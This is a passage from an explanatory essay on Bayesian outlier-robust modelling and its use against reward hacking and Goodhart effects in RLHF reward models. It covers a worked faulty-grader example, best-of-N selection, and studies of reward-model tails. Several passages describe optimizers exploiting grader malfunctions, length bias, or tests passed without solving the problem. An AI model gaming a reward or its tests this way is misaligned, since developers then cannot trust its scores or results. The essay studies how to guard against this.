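Removing the factor σ^d requires an error density that falls roughly like 1/|y|. *A Simple Proof of Posterior Robustness* credits Alain Desgagné with introducing suitable distributions, under the name log-regularly varying, in 2013 and 2015.

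One such distribution matches the normal density over the central 95% and has log-Pareto tails beyond that. Under a power law, the tail probability falls by a constant factor each time a large value is doubled, but here the value has to be squared, and the factor is about 8.5. About 1 draw in 53,000 exceeds 1,000, and 1 in 445,000 exceeds a million. By Gagnon's theorem, models with log-regularly varying errors can tolerate outliers in up to half of the data. He recommends them for regression, but adds that a t distribution with about 4 degrees of freedom is easier to compute with and sometimes does nearly as well.

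### Conflicts among many parameters

Each additional parameter creates new ways for the sources to conflict. In *Bayesian robustness modelling of location and scale parameters*, Andrade and O'Hagan (2011) noted that when both location and scale are unknown, the data, the prior for the location and the prior for the scale can all conflict. They derived the limiting posterior as a single observation goes to infinity, for different ways of resolving the conflict.

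In 2012 O'Hagan and Pericchi still saw a gap between the models the theory covered and those statisticians used. Much of the later work has concerned regression, where a prior can be wrong in more than one way. *Robustness Against Conflicting Prior Information in Regression* (Gagnon, 2023) distinguishes between a prior centred far from the truth and one centred only slightly off but far too narrow. In the first case, a t prior still affects the posterior, again through a power of σ, while a log-Pareto-tailed prior has no remaining effect. In the second, the prior's scale shrinks towards zero, and both kinds of prior fail. Gagnon proposes a density whose tails don't fall at all.

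Hierarchical models have received less attention. The batting averages provide a small example, with a group average M, a player's ability V = M + W and a record U = V + X. The analyst attributes an extreme record to whichever of W and X has the heavier tail, and in either case the record has little effect on the estimate of M. This argument assumes that the scales of W and X are known, but hierarchical models usually estimate them. Gagnon's 2025 survey of the theory lists linear regression, generalized linear models and survival models, but no general theorem for hierarchies.

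With several quantities, the direction of a conflict matters too. For two independent Cauchy variables, the joint density falls like 1/r² along an axis, where only one variable is extreme, and like 1/r⁴ along a diagonal, where both are. In the bivariate Cauchy distribution, which has one shared variance, it falls like 1/r³ in every direction. In the 1990s, Le and O'Hagan constructed bivariate distributions whose tail weight varies with direction, so that an analyst can treat a conflict in one quantity differently from a conflict in both.

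That distinction matters when only one grader fails. In *Outlier-Robust Bayesian Multivariate Analysis with Correlation-Intact Sandwich Mixture*, Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2025) proved the first general robustness theorem for vector data in which an outlier may affect a single coordinate. A shared variance would discount the sound coordinates along with the faulty one, so their model gives each coordinate its own random multiplier with a log-Pareto tail.

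The multipliers must also be able to take negative values. Suppose two graders' errors are positively correlated and the first grader's score is absurdly high. If its multiplier can only be positive, the underlying normal error must have been positive, which is evidence that the second grader's error is probably positive too. A multiplier that is equally likely to be positive or negative removes that evidence, so the analyst can discard the absurd score without distorting the estimated correlation. Hamura and colleagues show that the theorem fails for one-sided multipliers and for multipliers that give the scores t tails.

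A model that rejects extreme outcomes isn't necessarily protected against extreme inputs. In linear regression, a wrong outcome and a wrong explanatory variable both produce a large residual, so heavy-tailed errors handle both. Pia and Vanhatalo (2026) show in *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* that this doesn't hold for counts. The expected count is typically proportional to exp(βx), where x is the explanatory variable and β is its effect. If a corrupted x is enormous and the recorded count is 7, a positive β predicts far too many and a negative β predicts almost none, so only a β near zero fits. As x goes to infinity, the posterior for β collapses to a single point at zero, so one bad input makes the analyst certain that the variable has no effect, even if all her other data show that it has one.

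Pia and Vanhatalo restore outlier rejection by mixing two count models. They tested their models on polar bear data from the Kara Sea, in which a corrupted satellite image had produced one moderately wrong input. They found that this single error could change the results considerably. But for moderate input errors, a standard negative binomial model was generally as robust as the heavier-tailed models designed to reject infinitely large counts.

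## Reward models: what a posterior over reward can and cannot do

A developer with only one grader can't check its scores against another's, but she can model how it fails. Suppose the true values of an AI system's outputs follow a standard normal distribution. The grader's error is also standard normal for 99 outputs in 100, but on the remaining one the grader malfunctions and its error has a standard deviation of 100.

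If the grader worked, the expected true value at a score of u is u/2. If it malfunctioned, the score carries almost no information, and the expected true value is u/10,001. The odds that it worked are very nearly

99 × √(10,001/2) × exp(−u²/4)

The 99 is the prior odds against a malfunction, and the square root reflects how widely the scores from malfunctions are spread. The odds against a malfunction are 7,000 to 1 at a score of zero and fall to even at about 5.95.

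| Score | Probability of a malfunction | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.98 |
| 5 | 7% | 2.33 |
| 6 | 54% | 1.39 |
| 7 | 97% | 0.11 |

Suppose an agent generates a million outputs and picks the one with the highest score. That score will be about 385, almost certainly from a malfunction, and the true value of the chosen output will average 0.04, compared with 0 for an output picked at random. If the agent instead picks the output with the highest expected true value, it will choose one with a score just above 5 and get 2.33 on average. Malfunctions still lower this average, because an agent that could recognise them would get about 3.4.

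Above a score of about 9, the estimate rises again, by 1 for every 10,000 points, because a mixture of two normal distributions isn't truly heavy-tailed. It would pass 2.33 again at a score of about 23,000, which this grader will never produce.

*AISC team report*, written in 2023 by a group at the AI Safety Camp, analyses a version without this late rise. The error's standard deviation is drawn separately for each output from an exponential distribution. The error density then falls roughly like exp(−c|x|^(2/3)) for some constant c, which is slow enough for outlier rejection. As the score increases, the expected true value first rises, then falls back towards the prior mean.

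### What researchers have built

Most reward models give each output a single number without a measure of uncertainty. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what she wants. The function presumably led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind, so it is weak evidence about anything absent from them. A robot whose designer never thought about lava can then be unsure whether lava is bad, and a cautious robot will avoid it.

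By 2024 researchers were building Bayesian reward models for language models, typically with an approximately normal posterior for each output's reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these methods, including one from 2024 that learns the whole distribution of the reward and optimizes its lower quantiles.

They also show that a posterior over reward doesn't make an agent cautious by itself. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. If the reward is uncertain and the developer averages this factor over a normal posterior with mean μ and variance σ², the output's effective reward becomes

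μ + σ²/(2β)

The agent would then favor the outputs whose reward is most uncertain. This bonus depends on treating reward as the logarithm of a probability of success. An agent that maximizes expected reward would use μ without the bonus.

To make the agent cautious, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary that shifts the posterior towards low rewards, with a penalty on the shift that also depends on β. The effective reward becomes μ − σ²/(2β), which has the same variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used for ensembles, except that β sets its weight. In the faulty-grader example with β equal to 1, this penalty would move the agent's choice from a score just above 5 to about 4.7. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and they warn that five reward models estimate σ² poorly, with a relative error of about 71%.

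Both formulas come from averages of exp(r/β) or exp(−r/β), which are infinite when the posterior has power-law tails on both sides. Hahami and colleagues suggest quantile-based penalties for that case. If the prior is normal, a heavy-tailed error doesn't cause this problem. The posterior density is proportional to the prior times a bounded likelihood, so its tails fall at least as fast as the prior's.

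In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) built a model that expresses each reward as a weighted sum of non-negative features, with priors that push most features and weights towards zero. With 40,000 training comparisons, it was 74.2% accurate on held-out comparisons, against 68.8% for a standard reward model. On pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, one from a chat model trained on such rewards and one from the original model. On average they preferred the trained model's answer in 51% of the pairs and the original's in 31%.

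Those gains come mainly from ignoring misleading features, not from allowing for extreme errors. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) comes closer to the faulty-grader example. Its method penalizes an output more the further its internal features lie in directions where the reward model is uncertain. It estimates that uncertainty from the outputs of the model before reinforcement learning.

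Reward models with Student t errors seem to be rare, though researchers have used them in neighbouring fields. *Rethinking Likelihood distributions* (2026) recommends the t distribution as a robust default for Bayesian neural networks when the form of the noise is unknown. *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) studies agents that learn from noisy rewards by trial and error, and finds that a standard algorithm does much worse when the noise follows a t distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom. *ADPO* (2025) tests a method of preference training on data corrupted with Cauchy noise and with normal noise containing outliers, but does not use these distributions to model the errors.

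One reason may be that standard training already limits the damage from a wrong label. Developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers the first of two outputs with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between their rewards. If a label contradicts a large d, its pull on d approaches 1 without exceeding it, much as with double exponential errors. With a t distribution in place of the logistic one, the pull would fade as the contradiction grew. But both choices model only mistakes in the labels, and the faulty grader's mistakes on new outputs after training need a separate error model.

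### Measured tails

Whether that error model needs a heavy tail is partly an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's were ambiguous. One outlier suggested a heavy tail, and a standard estimator settled near 0.20 for the highest scores, which would mean a tail index of 5, but fluctuated elsewhere. In a more realistic test, they had Starling score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, and those scores also looked approximately normal.

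Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran an optimizer that altered sequences to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, and the chat model would have written it with a probability of about e^−1340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The same divergence would allow picking the best of about 1.7 million ordinary outputs. The search therefore found nothing like the enormous rewards at small KL divergence that their theorems about KL penalties describe.

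These tests could easily miss a rare fault. If one output in 10,000 triggered a malfunction, 16,000 samples would include no such outputs about 20% of the time, while a search through a million outputs would include about 100 of them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't search the whole space of sequences and that a stronger optimizer might find more. The two models were also small, even for 2024.

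A larger experiment also fits light tails. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. They derived a formula for the true gain from optimization by modelling it as selection among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons. The gain grows like the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It also implies that doubling the largest achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. But the large model both labelled the comparisons and scored the results, so the experiment couldn't reveal heavy-tailed errors in human labels.

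The tail of the scores is also a poor guide to whether optimization will fail. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they checked whether answers in the top eighth of scores were correct more often than answers in general. In six combinations, the top-scoring answers were correct less often, and all six involved writing code. A measure of how widely the top scores were spread predicted failures no better than chance.

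One of the six reward models, Starling-7B, appears to be the model that Kwa and colleagues had found to be light-tailed. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking one at random. A light tail in the scores therefore did not prevent the failure.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the distribution of the top scores to decide how cautiously to select an output for each prompt. Its scores have an upper limit, and the paper uses "heavy tail" to mean that many outputs score close to it.

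### Which would you believe?

O'Hagan and Pericchi suggest choosing tails by asking the analyst which of two sources of information she would believe if they gave very different values. The other source gets the heavier tail.

A reward designer can decide whether her prior or the error should have the heavier tail without knowing anything about distributions. If a formal proof checker accepts a proof of a theorem she thought was out of reach, she will probably believe the checker, so her prior should have the heavy tail. If a learned reward model gives an essay twice the score of anything in its training data, she will probably suspect the reward model, so the error should have the heavy tail. If a program passes every test in a difficult set, she may hesitate, because the system could have found a way to pass without solving the problem. Giving the prior and the error similar tails would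 represent her view, and the resulting posterior with two peaks would be a good reason to read the code.

Her answer therefore depends on the grader and the kind of output, so a single error distribution for all of a system's outputs is unlikely to represent it.

The designer also has to say how large a conflict must be before she changes her mind. The question Ratta and colleagues put to clinicians works here too. She can be asked at what score she would be evenly divided on whether the grader had malfunctioned. In the faulty-grader example the answer is 5.95. If she says 5.5 and keeps the standard deviation of 100, the implied malfunction rate is about 3.5% instead of 1%. She may find it easier to name that score than to guess the rate.

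### Tails that ordinary data can't reveal

Critics can object that the designer's answer is a guess about outputs unlike any she has seen, and that ordinary data cannot correct it. Gui and colleagues make the difficulty precise. Suppose that true quality lies between 0 and 1, and that two reward models are equally informative at every score outside the top fraction δ. If a developer picks the best of N outputs with each, the average true quality of her choices can differ by at most

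1 − (1 − δ)^N

For a δ of 1 in 10,000, the difference is at most 1 percentage point with 100 outputs but could reach 63 points with 10,000. An experiment with 100 outputs per prompt therefore provides almost no evidence about a fault that could dominate a search a hundred times as large. In their simulations with bounded true quality, t-distributed errors with 30 degrees of freedom showed no decline up to an N of 512, although the average true value must return to the prior mean as N grows.

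A developer doesn't need to know the whole tail if she limits her search to the range her evidence covers. Gui and colleagues used half of the labelled data for each combination to choose a limit on N, the number of answers sampled, and the other half to test it. In the six combinations where high scores were a bad sign, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with always picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers. A rule that chose at random among the high-scoring answers, favouring the highest, did almost as well. Both methods need answers that someone has checked for correctness.

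Limiting the number of outputs also has a theoretical advantage over a KL penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a class of tails that includes some heavier than exponential, the expected score of the best of n outputs grows no faster than a power of log n. This rules out reaching enormous scores with almost no KL divergence. The selected outputs may still be bad, since a subexponential error can account for nearly all of a high score.

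### Optimizing against the prior's mistakes

A deeper objection is that an agent that maximizes expected value will seek out whatever its prior gets wrong. *Embedded Agency* had treated the regressional form of Goodhart's law as beatable with a Bayes estimate. Abram Demski, who had helped make that claim, withdrew it in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He asks why a weighted average of several slightly wrong goals would be safe to optimize if a single one is dangerous, since the average is also a slightly wrong goal.

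Demski thinks that uncertainty about the goal gives an agent only a weak incentive to hedge, contrary to the usual view, because a goal's probability only sets the rate at which the agent will trade it against the others. One example in the discussion of his post is an agent that thinks its designer is equally likely to want paperclips or staples. It has no particular reason to make both, and if paperclips take slightly fewer resources to make, it may make nothing else. Demski argues that, without further assumptions, the true goal is guaranteed some consideration only if the agent gives it a probability above one half.

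One commenter replied that this assumes value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If the true goal involves steep losses when some key ingredient runs out, an agent that knows this will avoid those losses even if it gives that goal only a modest probability. Demski agreed that some further assumption is needed, but he wasn't sure he wanted it to be about resources.

Demski also points out that the guarantees behind Bayesian methods usually require the truth to be among the hypotheses. He prefers to require calibration, meaning that experience should reveal no systematic way to correct the estimates. A calibrated agent cannot keep accepting estimates that have repeatedly proved too high, but it may have no experience of extreme scores.

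In the faulty grader example, a modest mistake in the error model can remove its benefit. Suppose the designer correctly believes that 1% of scores are malfunctions but thinks that their errors have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 100. Her agent then values a score of 385 at 385/101, or 3.8, and no score below 20 at more than about 1.9. It therefore picks the highest of its million scores and gets 0.04 on average, the same as with no error model. The *AISC team report* similarly concludes that mistaken beliefs can bring Goodhart's law back, and describes an agent that maximizes a mistaken estimate as facing the law at a second level.

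A truly heavy tail removes this weakness. If the designer assumes t errors with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, her model is also wrong, and it makes her agent ignore high scores sooner than it should. The agent picks a score of about 3.3 and gets an average true value of about 1.65. That is less than the 2.33 available with the right model, but about 40 times what the agent with the wrong standard deviation gets. Giving up some true value protects against errors of any size, and the designer doesn't have to guess how large they are.

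This answers only part of Demski's objection, because the designer may also be wrong in her beliefs about the true values and in her assumption that the errors are unrelated to those values.

### Errors that depend on the output

Evidence from real reward models suggests that this assumption often fails. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score answers to math and coding problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

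When both groups of scores are normal, the higher average decides which group wins in a small sample and the larger variance decides it in a large one. Yano and colleagues estimate that the wrong answers catch up at a sample size of about

exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w are those for wrong ones. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, this is about 23 answers. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 it is about 270,000. Selection can thus fail with no heavy tail anywhere. It can also succeed when scores are heavy-tailed, provided that the correct answers have the heavier upper tail.

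One way to fix a grader like this is to let the error's spread depend on the output, as Bayesian reward models do by giving each output its own variance. Yano and colleagues instead try a method that needs no labels. They fit two normal distributions to the scores for a problem, assume that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers, and stop sampling when the top scores from the other are about to reach those from the first. With the reward model that failed most often, this improved accuracy on the problems where selection went wrong and needed fewer samples. The method depends on correctly identifying which distribution contains the correct answers, so it is weakest when wrong answers score higher on average.

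A posterior that wrongly assumes independence can still give some protection. Suppose the faulty grader malfunctions on 2% of outputs with a negative true value and on no others, so the overall rate is still 1%. The agent that picks the highest score now averages a true value of about −0.8, worse than choosing at random. The agent that assumes independence still picks a score just above 5 and averages about 2.27, barely less than before, because it avoids the extreme scores, where the dependence causes most of the harm.

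However, rejection cannot help with smaller errors. A reward model that overrates long answers by half a point doesn't conflict with anyone's expectations, so no choice of tail will reveal the bias. An optimizer can still exploit it by making every answer longer. Duan and colleagues reduced this kind of error by changing which features the reward model uses.

### Throwing away real breakthroughs

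A designer who guards against extreme scores may also lose the outputs that deserve them. Kwa and colleagues raise a related worry about clipping rewards to a fixed range. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Combining a heavy-tailed error with a normal prior has a similar effect, because the prior treats a breakthrough as practically impossible.

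If the designer thinks breakthroughs happen, she can include them in the prior. Suppose one output in 10,000 has a true value drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, while the grader still malfunctions once in 100. A score of 385 is then about 100 times as likely to come from a malfunction as from a breakthrough. But the expected true value of an output with that score is about 3.8, more than the agent can expect from any score near 5. Maximizing expected value now means picking the output with the highest score, even though that output is worthless 99% of the time.

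That choice depends on the guess of 1 in 10,000. If breakthroughs are ten times as rare, the score of 385 is worth about 0.4 and the agent should go back to a score near 5. The designer can avoid relying on the guess if she can inspect outputs before using them. Under her original assumptions, about 1 in 100 of the outputs that score above 100 is a real breakthrough, with an average true value of about 150. Whether she should look for that breakthrough depends on what 100 inspections cost and whether an inspector can tell a breakthrough from a malfunction.
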